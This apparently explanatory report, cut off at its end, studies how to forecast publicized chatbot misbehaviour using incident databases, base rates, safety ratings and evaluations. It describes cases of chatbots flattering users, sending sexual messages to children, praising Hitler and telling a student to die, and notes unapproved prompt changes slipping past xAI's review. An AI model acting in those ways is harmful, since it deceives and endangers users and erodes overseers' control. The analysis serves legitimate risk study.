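Steph's discovery took almost two years to reach the public. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* defines reporting lag as the time between an incident and the publication of its first report. By a similar measure, the lag varied greatly among the chatbots in the earlier episodes.

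| Misbehavior | Where it appeared | Delay before wide attention |
|---|---|---|
| Tay's racist tweets | In public | Hours |
| Gemini's historical pictures | In private, but easy to share | About three weeks from launch |
| Sydney's insults to a user in India | In private, then on a support forum | About three months |
| Talkie's abuse of a 12-year-old | In private | Nearly two years |

Four chosen cases cannot establish a rule, but the order is what one would expect if visibility matters.

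Statistics on reporting delays leave out incidents that are still unreported. Suppose that half of all private incidents come out within a month and the rest after two years. At the end of 2026, a chart of that year's incidents would include only incidents from the quick half, and the average delay would appear to be less than a month. Counts have the same problem. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the numbers for past years keep changing.

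The database also ranks news sites by how many of its reports each one published, but this ranking is a poor guide to who finds misbehavior. Richards and colleagues counted 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, or about five per incident. In the Talkie case, most of the articles repeated what two newsrooms had found, and the same happened with Meta's chatbots. Dozens of outlets can repeat a finding within a day, but the chance of a first story about a private chatbot depends on a few reporters who can spend weeks talking to it.

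### Does novelty fade?

Mengesha and colleagues include novelty among the traits that help an incident become news, which suggests that the same misbehavior should get less coverage the second time. Talkie is a counterexample. The Herald Sun had already described sexual conversations between Talkie's characters and a supposed child, but the second investigation got much wider coverage, reaching readers in Pakistan, India, China and the United States.

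The fault was already familiar, but it became international news when a famous company, Apple, decided to act on it. The headlines in The Express Tribune, Prokerala and 凤凰网, and those of Faisal and Sorace, all begin with the word "Apple".

Meta's chatbots also made the news twice. DailyAI's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Exposed* (2025) summarizes tests by The Wall Street Journal, which found that the chatbots held sexually explicit conversations with accounts labeled as underage. IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026) describes how 404 Media found, a year and a half later, that Meta's newer chatbot, Muse, engaged in explicit role-play as real women. This is weaker evidence because the second case involved a different product and different victims.

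A third case is self-harm, where both database entries for 2024 were individual suicides. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six were individual cases, three were safety tests of chatbots, and three were broader accounts covering many people. The first deaths seem to have made the subject newsworthy enough for even a test result to become news.

These examples are biased because they include only repeats that the press covered. A fair test would start from the misbehavior instead of the coverage. For example, researchers could find faults of similar severity in several products, some occurring for the first time and some for the second, and count the articles about each.

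Media attention to whole subjects does fade. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted media reports into 14 themes, including child safety, synthetic media, privacy, cyberattacks and health. Some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some came and went, and others declined. A declining share doesn't have to mean fewer stories. If privacy accounts for 20 of 100 stories one year and 30 of 300 the next, its share falls from 20% to 10% even though it gets 10 more stories.

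*Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found a similar turnover of topics in the AI Incident Database. Robots were prominent from 2015 to 2018 and then faded, self-driving cars stayed in the news throughout, and reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023. Reports dipped in 2022 because of problems in collecting the data, so an apparent loss of interest may only mean that fewer people were filing articles.

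I would therefore not lower my estimate of the chance of a story just because a chatbot has misbehaved in the same way before. A repeat with no new victim, company or consequence probably gets less coverage, but repeats usually involve something new to report.

### Forecasting attention

The day after Steph found her daughter's chat, someone who knew about it could have predicted with near certainty that Talkie would abuse other children, but would have had no good reason to expect worldwide coverage in November 2026. The coverage depended on two newsrooms choosing to investigate and on Apple's response.

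Media attention can become easier to predict shortly before a story breaks. Reporters ask a company to comment on their findings before they publish, and courts schedule hearings in advance. If the tracking site was right, anyone watching Apple's storefronts had a week's notice that something had happened to Talkie, but couldn't tell from the storefronts what it was.

The wording of a forecast should also allow for the delay before misbehavior is reported. The forecast "Talkie will send sexual messages to children in 2025" may have to stay open for years, and if nobody ever investigates, it will look like a false alarm even if it was correct. The forecast "a major outlet will report in 2025 that Talkie sent sexual messages to children that year" can be scored at the end of 2025.

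## Base rates: what past incidents say about the next one

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases. If 5 of the last 40 chatbot launches led to a scandal, the base rate is one in eight, which is a rough starting estimate for the next launch if nothing else is known about it. Calculating a base rate doesn't require understanding how chatbots work, but it does require a list of launches that went well along with those that went badly, and the public databases list only failures.

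### Why a count is not a rate

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Until 2022 the number had stayed below 100 a year. The OECD's automated monitor, which scans news in many languages, found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database's volunteers and editors recorded in all of 2025.

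The expected number of entries is a product of three things:

entries = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents that get an entry

Growth in any of the three could have produced the rise of 55 percent from 2024 to 2025.

A survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey has a denominator because it includes organizations where nothing went wrong. The share reporting an AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, though among organizations with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30 to 50 percent. The unchanged overall share still contrasts sharply with a 55 percent rise. The OECD similarly notes that AI incidents have been getting more media attention while shrinking as a share of all AI news.

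The share of incidents that get an entry depends partly on what the database's editors are researching. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries added from May through July 2026, 15 of which concern Kosovo. Reports of fabricated media around Kosovo's election had prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backward. He warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. By contrast, the millions of sexualized images from Grok are mostly covered by a single entry in his February roundup. Going by the dates in that roundup, 45 of its 108 entries describe events from before the three months it covers, including one from 2020.

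Chatbots also make up a small share of the total. Atherton put 11 of the 148 entries in a group for chatbots and the personal harm they may do, and 9 of 109 in a similar group in the May roundup. The true share is higher than these counts suggest, about 8 percent combined, because some chatbot errors appear under other headings, such as political misinformation. But systems for generating video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries. An increase in fake investment advertisements could therefore double the yearly total without any change in how chatbots behave.

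### A forecast of the count

In January 2026 a team that had started at an AI forecasting hackathon published a statistical model of the database's yearly totals. It projected a sixfold to elevenfold rise by 2030. The core of the model is a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, with a break in 2021, when the number of entries began to climb faster. Leaving out some refinements, it looks like this:

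log μ(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − 2021)

Here μ(*t*) is the expected number of incidents in year *t*. This number grows by a factor of e^*b* each year before 2021 and e^(*b*+*c*) each year after. The team gave recent years more weight and kept the forecast from falling. Because 2025 was unfinished, the team scaled up the count so far using the share of a year's total that had usually accumulated by that month. A separate regression divided each year's total among seven kinds of risk, none specific to chatbots.

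To estimate the uncertainty, the team ran the forecast many times with random changes. They resampled the model's past errors, let growth vary more than a Poisson model allows, and varied the shares of the seven risks. The middle 90 percent of the results fell between about 1,250 and 2,500 incidents in 2030, with a median of 1,902.

The median forecast starts at 302 incidents in 2025 and grows by about 44 percent a year. Extending the recent trend would have given nearly the same forecast, since reports had risen by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 (Booth, 2026, in TIME). The headline also uses a low starting point, comparing 2030 with the 215 incidents that the team's table gives for 2024. Measured from the 302 forecast for 2025, the rise is fourfold to eightfold.

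The team tested the model by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time using only data from before that year. They compared its forecasts with those of a naive baseline, which scaled the average of the previous three years by recent growth.

| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
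| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average error | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model had a lower average error than the baseline only because of 2024. The baseline was closer in the other two years. The model might be better at following sudden growth, as the team argues, but one year is little evidence for that.

The test was also easier than a real forecast would have been. At the start of 2022, a forecaster would have had at most one year of data after the supposed break in 2021, and little reason to build a model around it. The team knew about the break because it had seen the following years. It also adjusted the width of its 90 percent ranges until all three test years fell inside them. Even without that adjustment, getting all three years right would be weak evidence, because ranges that are right only 60 percent of the time will be right three times out of three about 22 percent of the time.

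The model can be roughly checked against Stanford HAI's count of 362 incidents for 2025, which is 60 above the model's median. Part of the gap comes from revisions, since Stanford HAI also has 233 incidents for 2024 where the team had 215. It is too early to grade the 2026 forecast of 438. The AI Incident Database had reached entry 1828 by mid-November 2026, with 467 added since the beginning of February, but many of those entries describe events from earlier years.

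The team acknowledges that it forecast recorded incidents, not harm, that it ignored future laws, and that growth cannot continue forever. It also notes that one person compiled half of the reports. If that person had time to compile twice as many next year and everyone else compiled the same number, reports would rise by 50 percent with no change in AI.

### Corrections from public health

Epidemiologists have long worked with data that arrive late, miss many cases and surge when a disease is in the news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies epidemiological methods to AI incidents, making up to three corrections.

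The first step is to correct recent incident counts for reporting delay. If half of all incidents normally reach the database within two months, ten recorded incidents from two months ago suggest that about twenty occurred. For incidents involving self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days.

Next they divide by exposure. For self-driving cars they use the miles driven in California, which companies have to report. Nobody counts how often people make deepfakes, so they use the number of stars, or public bookmarks, that GitHub users have given to eight popular programs for making them. Each star loses half its weight every two years. Stars measure programmers' interest, so they could miss a surge in use by everyone else.

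Finally they adjust for media attention, using the number of Google searches for "deepfake". (They left this step out for self-driving cars, where they judged that bursts of attention were too short to matter.) The expected number of incidents is then

expected incidents = exposure × e^(*a* + *b* × searches)

and anything above that number suggests a higher risk. For chatbots this correction could easily go too far. Grok's praise of Hitler presumably sent many people to Google, so a model that treated those searches as the cause of the coverage would subtract part of the incident itself.

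Algorithms sort the months in the corrected series into phases such as "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". In the last of these, the harm continues but at a lower rate because of countermeasures.

Self-driving cars offer an unusual chance to check the results, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days, whether or not it makes the news. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. In their comparison, which starts in 2019, the database had at most four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month in California.

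The media-based count and the number of collisions had a monthly correlation of only 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, so the count explained about 1.5 percent of the monthly variation in collisions. Allowing for a two-month reporting delay raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The researchers then classified each month twice, once from each series. The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

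κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement comes from 46 months in which the database had no incidents, although California had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, which is better but still poor.

The comparison is a little unfair to the database, because some of its incidents happened outside California or involved Teslas under human supervision, and the Californian reports on autonomous cars would not be expected to cover those. Still, self-driving collisions happen on public streets and leave physical damage, so a database that misses most of them is unlikely to be a good measure of what chatbots say in private.

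Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models alone are inadequate and that panels of experts should interpret the data. As a demonstration, they used only the database's reports to identify three turning points in California: the first incident involving Waymo in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's exit after a car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. But they had already seen the Californian data and knew what had happened. A fair retrospective test would need experts who didn't know the outcome, and they would be hard to find for events this famous.

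A database built from news stories is a poor record of actual events such as collisions, but this matters less for predicting publicized misbehavior than for predicting harm, because press coverage is part of what the forecaster is trying to predict. Such a database may still be a reasonable record of scandals.

They also found that incident counts vary more than a Poisson model predicts, which applies to scandals too. A Poisson model assumes that incidents arrive independently, which makes the variance of the counts, a measure of their spread, equal to their average. In both the self-driving and the deepfake data, the variance was 12 to 14 times the average. With an average of 200 incidents, a Poisson model would put about two thirds of the counts between 186 and 214. If the variance were 13 times as large, that range would be about 149 to 251. The January forecast allowed for extra spread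 in its simulations, but any simple calculation that treats incidents as independent will give too narrow a range.

### Incidents per unit of use

Insurers need an incident rate to set a price for each customer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares the growth of incidents with the growth of AI use, using an index for each that is set to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: relevant entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. The disclosures include reports of illegal content and banned accounts. The usage index combines the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending gets double weight.

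By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20 percent of their 2023 level. When Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation leaving out one series at a time, the result ranged from 11 to 31 percent of the 2023 level. When they left out two at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. In the exception, the incident index contained only the companies' own disclosures, which had little data for 2023.

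These tests show that no single series produces the decline, but they can't correct a bias that several series share. The researchers suspect that the press reports a shrinking share of AI's failures as AI becomes routine, which would lower the ratio even if AI got no safer. Usage measured by the amount of text also grows faster than the number of questions, because newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Other biases raise the ratio. When a company spends more on detecting abuse, it bans more accounts, and the incident index counts those bans even if they prevented harm.

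Trout and colleagues call their result directional and note that three yearly data points are too few to establish a trend. Their only comparison within a single company also shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by about 12 percent. At that pace, it would fall by less than a quarter over two years.

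If the 80 percent figure is right, a chatbot conversation was less likely to cause an incident in 2025 than in 2023. The number of incidents still rose almost fourfold because use grew much faster than safety improved, so a company faced a greater risk of bad publicity over the year.

Use is also a poor measure of exposure for scandals that follow a change to the product, as Grok's did in July 2025.

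### Failures per launch

Counting launches or changes instead of messages avoids this problem. No public list of chatbot launches seems to exist, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 5 of the 40 chatbots launched so far failed publicly within a month of launch.

The obvious estimate for the next launch is 5/40, or 12.5 percent. A common refinement, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success:

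P(next launch fails) = (5 + 1) / (40 + 2) ≈ 14%

The rule follows from treating every possible failure rate as equally likely before seeing any data. It changes the estimate little when there are 40 launches, but it prevents absurd estimates when there are only a few. For example, a maker with three launches and no failures gets an estimate of 20 percent instead of zero.

The 14 percent is itself uncertain. Under the same assumptions, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate lies between about 7 and 24 percent. This affects predictions about several launches. If the rate were exactly 6/42, the chance of at least one failure in the next ten launches would be

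1 − (36/42)^10 ≈ 79%

Taking the uncertainty into account means updating the estimate after each success. The chance that the next launch goes well is 36/42. If it does, the chance for the one after is 37/43, and so on:

1 − (36/42 × 37/43 × … × 45/51) ≈ 75%

The probability that at least one launch fails is lower because all ten share the same unknown failure rate. If the rate is low, all ten will probably go well. If it is high, several may fail, but failures after the first don't add to this probability.

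### Which launches are comparable

Now suppose one maker was responsible for two of the five failures and had launched only four chatbots. The rule gives (2 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 50 percent, for its next launch. The same rule gives about 11 percent for the other makers, which had three failures in 36 launches. Both calculations are correct, and the results differ because they use different reference classes.

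Every launch belongs to many reference classes. A new version of Grok is a chatbot, an xAI product, a program that posts in public, and perhaps an image generator. The cases in a narrower class are more like the new launch, but there are fewer of them. With only four launches, the 90 percent range for the maker's failure rate runs from about 19 to 81 percent, which is so wide that it is almost useless.

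The maker with the worst record may have been unlucky, so that record may not be typical of the maker. Suppose ten equally careful makers have four launches each, and every launch has a 12.5 percent chance of failure. The chance that a particular maker has at least two failures is about 8 percent, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 56 percent.

Statisticians usually combine the two classes instead of choosing between them. If *s* is the maker's number of failures, *n* its number of launches, and *m* the failure rate of the other makers, the combined estimate is

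*p* = (*s* + *k* × *m*) / (*n* + *k*)

The number *k* is the weight given to other makers' record, measured in launches by the maker in question. The more alike makers are, the larger *k* should be.

| How alike makers are | *k* | Estimate for the maker's next launch |
|---|---|---|
| Very different | 2 | 37% |
| Somewhat alike | 10 | 22% |
| Nearly the same | 40 | 14% |

A researcher who had a good list of launches by many makers could estimate *k* from how much the makers' records differ. Otherwise, a forecaster has to choose *k* by judgment and should at least state it before the launch.

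xAI's own record deserves a lot of weight because its failures in February and May 2025 both involved instructions that somebody had added without approval, which suggested a continuing weakness in how the company controlled changes. Two unrelated accidents would have been less useful for predicting the next one. A company's record becomes less relevant once the company fixes the cause, but outsiders often can't tell whether it has.

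The largest reference class is not necessarily the safest choice. Before launching Tay, Microsoft had an enormous sample from XiaoIce's 40 million users, but it came from private conversations in another country. A larger sample reduces random error but not the error from comparing unlike cases. Forecasters can guard against choosing a convenient class by calculating the estimate for several plausible ones. If the estimates range from 14 to 50 percent, the choice of class is the main source of uncertainty, and reporting only one estimate would hide it.

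### How specific a base rate can be

Base rates work best for predicting that some chatbot will misbehave publicly. Counting only the best-known episodes, there was one in 2023, two in 2024, four in 2025 and at least two in 2026. That makes nine in four years, or 2.25 a year. If such episodes arrived independently, the chance of at least one in 2027 would be

1 − e^(−2.25) ≈ 89%

The nine incidents aren't independent, since four of them involved Grok. Without Grok, the average is 1.25 a year, and the chance of at least one in a given year is about 71 percent. Both figures are probably too low, because including lesser scandals would bring the count well above nine. Some chatbot will therefore almost certainly embarrass its maker in 2027.

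Base rates can also help predict which product will fail. Grok had four episodes in about a year, well ahead of any competitor, and by the summer of 2025 a forecaster could already have ranked it the most likely to fail next. To turn that ranking into a probability, the forecaster would need the missing list of launches and changes.

Base rates are much less useful for predicting the kind of misbehavior. Few of the nine episodes resembled an earlier one, so the best guess would have been that the next scandal would differ from the last. A forecaster who relied on past cases would have given flattery a very low probability, because none of the episodes before April 2025 had involved it.

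At a rate of 2.25 major episodes a year, the chance of a new one in any given week is about 4 percent. Someone who hadn't read Grok's instructions could reasonably have made that forecast for the week of July 7, 2025, but they would have made the same forecast for the week before. Base rates of scandals also can't predict what share of a chatbot's replies will be bad, because each scandal counts as one event whether it involved one reply or a million.

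## Release practices as predictors

By the summer of 2025 a forecaster could have ranked Grok the chatbot most likely to fail next, but only because it had already failed. A maker's release practice, which is how it tests, stages, documents, monitors and changes a product, exists before the first failure. If careless makers fail more often, a forecaster could pick them out in advance. The argument has four premises:

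1. Makers differ in their release practices.
2. Outsiders can see the differences before a product fails.
3. Makers with worse practices have more public failures.
4. Nothing else explains this, such as more users, replies that anyone can read, or a deliberately provocative persona.

Makers clearly do differ. The rest of the argument is harder to defend.

### What outsiders can see

| Practice | Example | What outsiders knew beforehand |
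|---|---|---|
| Releasing in stages | Microsoft opened Bing's chatbot to a limited group first | Microsoft had announced it |
| Acting on early testers' complaints | OpenAI launched the flattering ChatGPT despite some testers' unease | Nothing |
| Publishing a safety report | xAI released Grok 4 without one | The report was missing |
| Reviewing changes to the system prompt | Somebody got around xAI's review in May 2025 | That an unapproved change had slipped through in February |
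| Being able to roll back | OpenAI restored the previous ChatGPT in about a day | Little, until OpenAI needed to do it |

Outsiders can easily see whether a company releases a chatbot in stages, but Bing's misbehavior made headlines during a limited release. OpenAI also tried its April 2025 update on a small share of users first. A staged release gives the company a chance to stop, but that helps little if nobody acts on what the early users report. Microsoft had already tested Sydney in India, where at least one user complained on Microsoft's own forum. How a company treats such complaints probably matters more than whether it releases in stages, and outsiders usually learn about it only afterward.

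Companies also decide what raters see. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell whether a company has poor practices or discloses too little about them. Its researchers cannot check most of what companies tell them and have to assume that official reports are truthful.

### Missing and late safety reports

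A safety report, usually called a system card or model card, describes the tests a maker ran on a model and their results. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without one (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that Google and OpenAI at least "do something, anything" to assess safety before release and document what they find, while xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" that the company hadn't tested for dangerous capabilities. Futurism, which reported the exchange, concluded that outsiders could not tell who was right. A missing report is therefore evidence, but not proof, that a maker didn't run tests.

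Grok praised Hitler the day before Grok 4 was released, so the lack of a report for Grok 4 could not have helped predict it. But on July 7 a forecaster could have used the fact that xAI had never published a model card for any model. It published its first in August, along with a risk management framework, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

Under the framework, xAI would release a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50 percent on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. A week later the company announced a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9 percent. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes in a postscript that xAI did not directly acknowledge breaking its rule, but argued that the result posed no serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant.

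xAI's documentation was improving in the months before its largest scandal, the flood of sexualized images around New Year 2026. A forecaster who took publication as a sign of care would have lowered their estimate of the risk shortly before the scandal. More documentation of the same kind might not have helped either. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but a chatbot can embarrass its maker in many ways that fall outside those categories.

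Two OpenAI models allow a comparison within a single company. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025 and did not consider a frontier model, and no comparable scandal followed. GPT-4o had a card from 2024, but an update that same month made it flatter users. The card described the model as OpenAI had tested it eight months earlier, so it could not cover later changes.

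### Ratings and the failures that followed

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its index, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), in December 2024, four months before the ChatGPT flattery episode. Independent experts graded six companies in six areas. Grades in one area, Current Harms, depend largely on how a company's models perform on safety tests. The last column of the table below counts the episodes in this report's main list.

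| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current Harms | Main episodes in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | 2.13 | B- | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | 1.55 | C+ | 0 |
| OpenAI | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | 1 |
| Zhipu AI | D | 1.11 | D+ | 0 |
| xAI | D- | 0.75 | D | 3 |
| Meta | F | 0.65 | D | 0 |

Meta had the lowest overall score, so anyone forecasting from the scores would have expected the most episodes there. Lower scores did go with more episodes, with a correlation of −0.43, but with only six companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation also depends too heavily on one company, and on one decision about what to count, to support a forecast. It shrinks to −0.03 if xAI is left out. With xAI included, it becomes −0.64 if The Wall Street Journal's tests of Meta's chatbots count as an episode.

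Release practices were a worse predictor in the next test. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed xAI fourth of seven, nine days after the Hitler posts. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced another edition, released on December 2. That edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed xAI fourth of eight, ahead of Z.ai (the renamed Zhipu), Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Within a month, Grok was digitally undressing strangers in images on X. Consumer groups had warned about its image tools in August, before the institute stopped collecting evidence on November 8.

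Ratings by SaferAI, a French nonprofit, are narrower and cover the documents in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The July 2025 ratings found serious weaknesses even at Anthropic, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A fuller study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored 12 companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic led with 34 percent, and OpenAI had 33. xAI scored 16 percent, close to the median of 18. Magic, Naver and Cohere scored lower but had no scandal comparable to xAI's.

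In July 2026 xAI finally dropped to seventh of nine in the institute's index, with an F. By then the institute had added an indicator for major safety incidents, and xAI's entry included the image flood, so the grade partly reflects that failure rather than predicting it. Willison (2025) quotes Ian Bicking, who argued after the Hitler posts that xAI's approach to safety must be looser because other models can't be pushed into Nazism by a tweak to the prompt. Bicking may well be right, but he inferred the practice from the failure, whereas a forecaster has to measure the practice before the failure happens.

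The July 2026 grades can be tested fairly only against later events. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth. Later that year, reporters found Meta's Muse chatbot engaging in explicit role-play as real women.

The Current Harms grades matched the scandals better than the overall grades did. In December 2025 xAI got the only F in Current Harms, but a C for sharing information helped to offset it in the overall grade. A year earlier, xAI and Meta had shared the lowest Current Harms grade. Meta's was still only a D- in July 2026, though its overall rank had improved. This pattern is easy to find once the scandals are known, and it has exceptions, such as Mistral, which got an F in Current Harms in July 2026 without a chatbot scandal. If the pattern holds up, it would support the argument from release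 practice in an odd way, because it would suggest that forecasters should look more at how chatbots behave in tests and less at their makers' policies.

### Well-rated failures and quiet laggards

OpenAI has ranked second in every edition of the index since July 2025. Yet the Future of Life Institute's 2026 list of incidents includes lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a 16-year-old's suicide and told a 19-year-old that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. The entries for DeepSeek and Mistral, the two lowest-ranked companies, describe an unprotected database, cyberattacks and stolen source code rather than anything a chatbot wrote.

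Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), gave Microsoft and xAI 3 percent and DeepSeek 1 percent in July 2025. None of the main episodes since then has involved Microsoft or DeepSeek. Their chatbots may still have misbehaved often without reporters finding out, particularly DeepSeek's, because many of its users write in Chinese.

Broken promises are also a poor predictor of publicized misbehavior. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and had not done so. One of them was MiniMax, whose app Talkie later sent sexual messages to children. None of the other five (01.AI, Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) has had an episode on the main list.

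There are too few cases to tell whether release practices predict scandals. When one of eight companies has a scandal, the lowest-rated company has a one-in-eight chance of being that company by luck, so a single correct prediction is weak evidence. Two independent correct predictions in a row would be stronger evidence, with a one-in-64 chance of happening by luck, but repeated failures by Grok don't count as independent.

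Suppose that 10 percent of careful makers' launches fail and 20 percent of careless makers' launches do. A researcher would need about 200 launches of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent significance level. The main list has only nine episodes since 2023.

### Users, audiences and personas

Raw incident counts make the companies with the best safety ratings look worst. *Whose Risks Count?* collected AI incidents of all kinds from three databases. OpenAI was linked to more of them than any company listed with the American securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's owner. The private companies with the next most incidents were TikTok, Anthropic and X. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold the top three places in the safety index, but they also have enormous numbers of users. Testing whether good practice helps would require the number of incidents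 per conversation, which outsiders can't calculate for most products.

Public output can create a false link in the other direction. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot that posts publicly has a 50 percent chance of a scandal and a private one has a 10 percent chance, no matter how careful their makers are.

| | Public chatbots | Private chatbots | Expected scandals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 careful makers | 2 | 8 | 1.8 |
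| 10 careless makers | 8 | 2 | 4.2 |

The careless makers have more than twice as many scandals, though carelessness caused none of them. Removing the effect of public posting would require comparing careful and careless makers whose chatbots all post in public. That is nearly impossible now because, among the chatbots from companies in the index, only Grok's scandals came mainly from public replies on a social network.

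Grok's persona complicates the use of release practices as predictors. Its instructions encouraged offensive replies, so some were likely even with good testing. But approving those instructions without first testing their effects was also a release practice. The persona and the weak testing may both have resulted from what xAI's managers wanted. If so, a missing safety report could be a useful warning sign even if publishing one would not have changed Grok's behavior.

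Ratings can help a forecaster predict failures even if a confounder explains the correlation, as long as they add something to what the forecaster already knows. Anyone following Grok in late 2025 knew that it posted in public, had a provocative persona and had failed three times that year. Learning that xAI ranked fourth of eight in a safety index would have added very little, and would probably have made the forecast worse.

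### The missing statistical test

No published study appears to have tested whether chatbot makers with better release practices have fewer public failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which analyzes 1,123 incidents, notes a closely related gap in earlier research, which had no quantitative evidence on whether companies' internal monitoring is associated with better compliance. Stelling and colleagues say that bringing typical frameworks up to the level of leading ones could make AI substantially safer, but only "assuming" that better frameworks are associated with lower risk.

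*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation in which spending on safety changes a company's chance of an incident. The chance starts at 20 percent per round and rises with market share. Since the researchers built the link between safety spending and incidents into the model, its results can't be evidence that the link exists.

A survey by the consulting firm EY found that companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees reported far fewer risks from AI. Those companies mostly use AI rather than make chatbots. The results were also self-reported, and a company with an oversight committee may be reluctant to admit that the committee isn't working.

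Safety reports could become less useful as predictors, as companies' cybersecurity disclosures did. Studies cited in *Whose Risks Count?* found that these disclosures were associated with later breaches, presumably because companies in more danger had more to disclose. The link weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose cybersecurity risks whatever their exposure. Similarly, California now requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, so careless ones will have them too.

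Disclosure can still do good even if it doesn't help predict misbehavior. The same paper cites research showing that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

### Which company, what kind and how long

On this evidence, general ratings are a poor guide to which company will fail next. Raters fairly consistently rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the rest, but two of those three have had major chatbot scandals. The order also depends on the rater. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score.

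Ratings are even less useful for predicting the kind of failure, because they focus on catastrophic risks. Companies' warnings tend to be too broad to help. When Gemini told a student to die in November 2024, Alphabet's annual filing had already disclosed that type of risk. But *Whose Risks Count?* found that almost half of the valid matches between incidents and earlier disclosures were based on a general sentence about all of the company's AI.

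Specific gaps in practice, such as xAI's weak control over prompt changes and its limited safeguards on image tools, are much better evidence that a chatbot will misbehave publicly than a company's average grade.

Release practices did not predict how long two failures lasted in 2025. OpenAI was rated higher than xAI, but ChatGPT's flattery lasted about five days and Grok's praise of Hitler lasted 16 hours. Most of the difference comes from how much easier Grok's failure was to recognize. OpenAI had the means to act, since it told the Future of Life Institute that it can quickly roll back a model worldwide.

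A company that can roll back a release quickly may still wait to do so. In July 2025 xAI disabled Grok's replies within hours of noticing a problem. When the image flood came, the company responded on January 4 by blaming users who made illegal content. Even after it restricted the Grok account in mid-January, investigators found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. xAI could have stopped sooner, but how long the flood lasted depended on when the company was willing to treat the images as its own failure.

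## Pre-deployment evaluations: estimating misbehavior before release

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's behavior before the public can use it. It is more direct evidence than a company's policies because it is based on what the model writes. But developers have mostly designed these tests to find out whether a model can fail, so they choose difficult or dangerous messages. A forecaster needs to know how often the model will fail when ordinary people use it.

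### Why a hard-prompt test does not give a rate

OpenAI's system cards include results on Challenging Prompts, a collection of real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared these results with how often the same models misbehaved in ChatGPT after release. These are some of the figures for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026:

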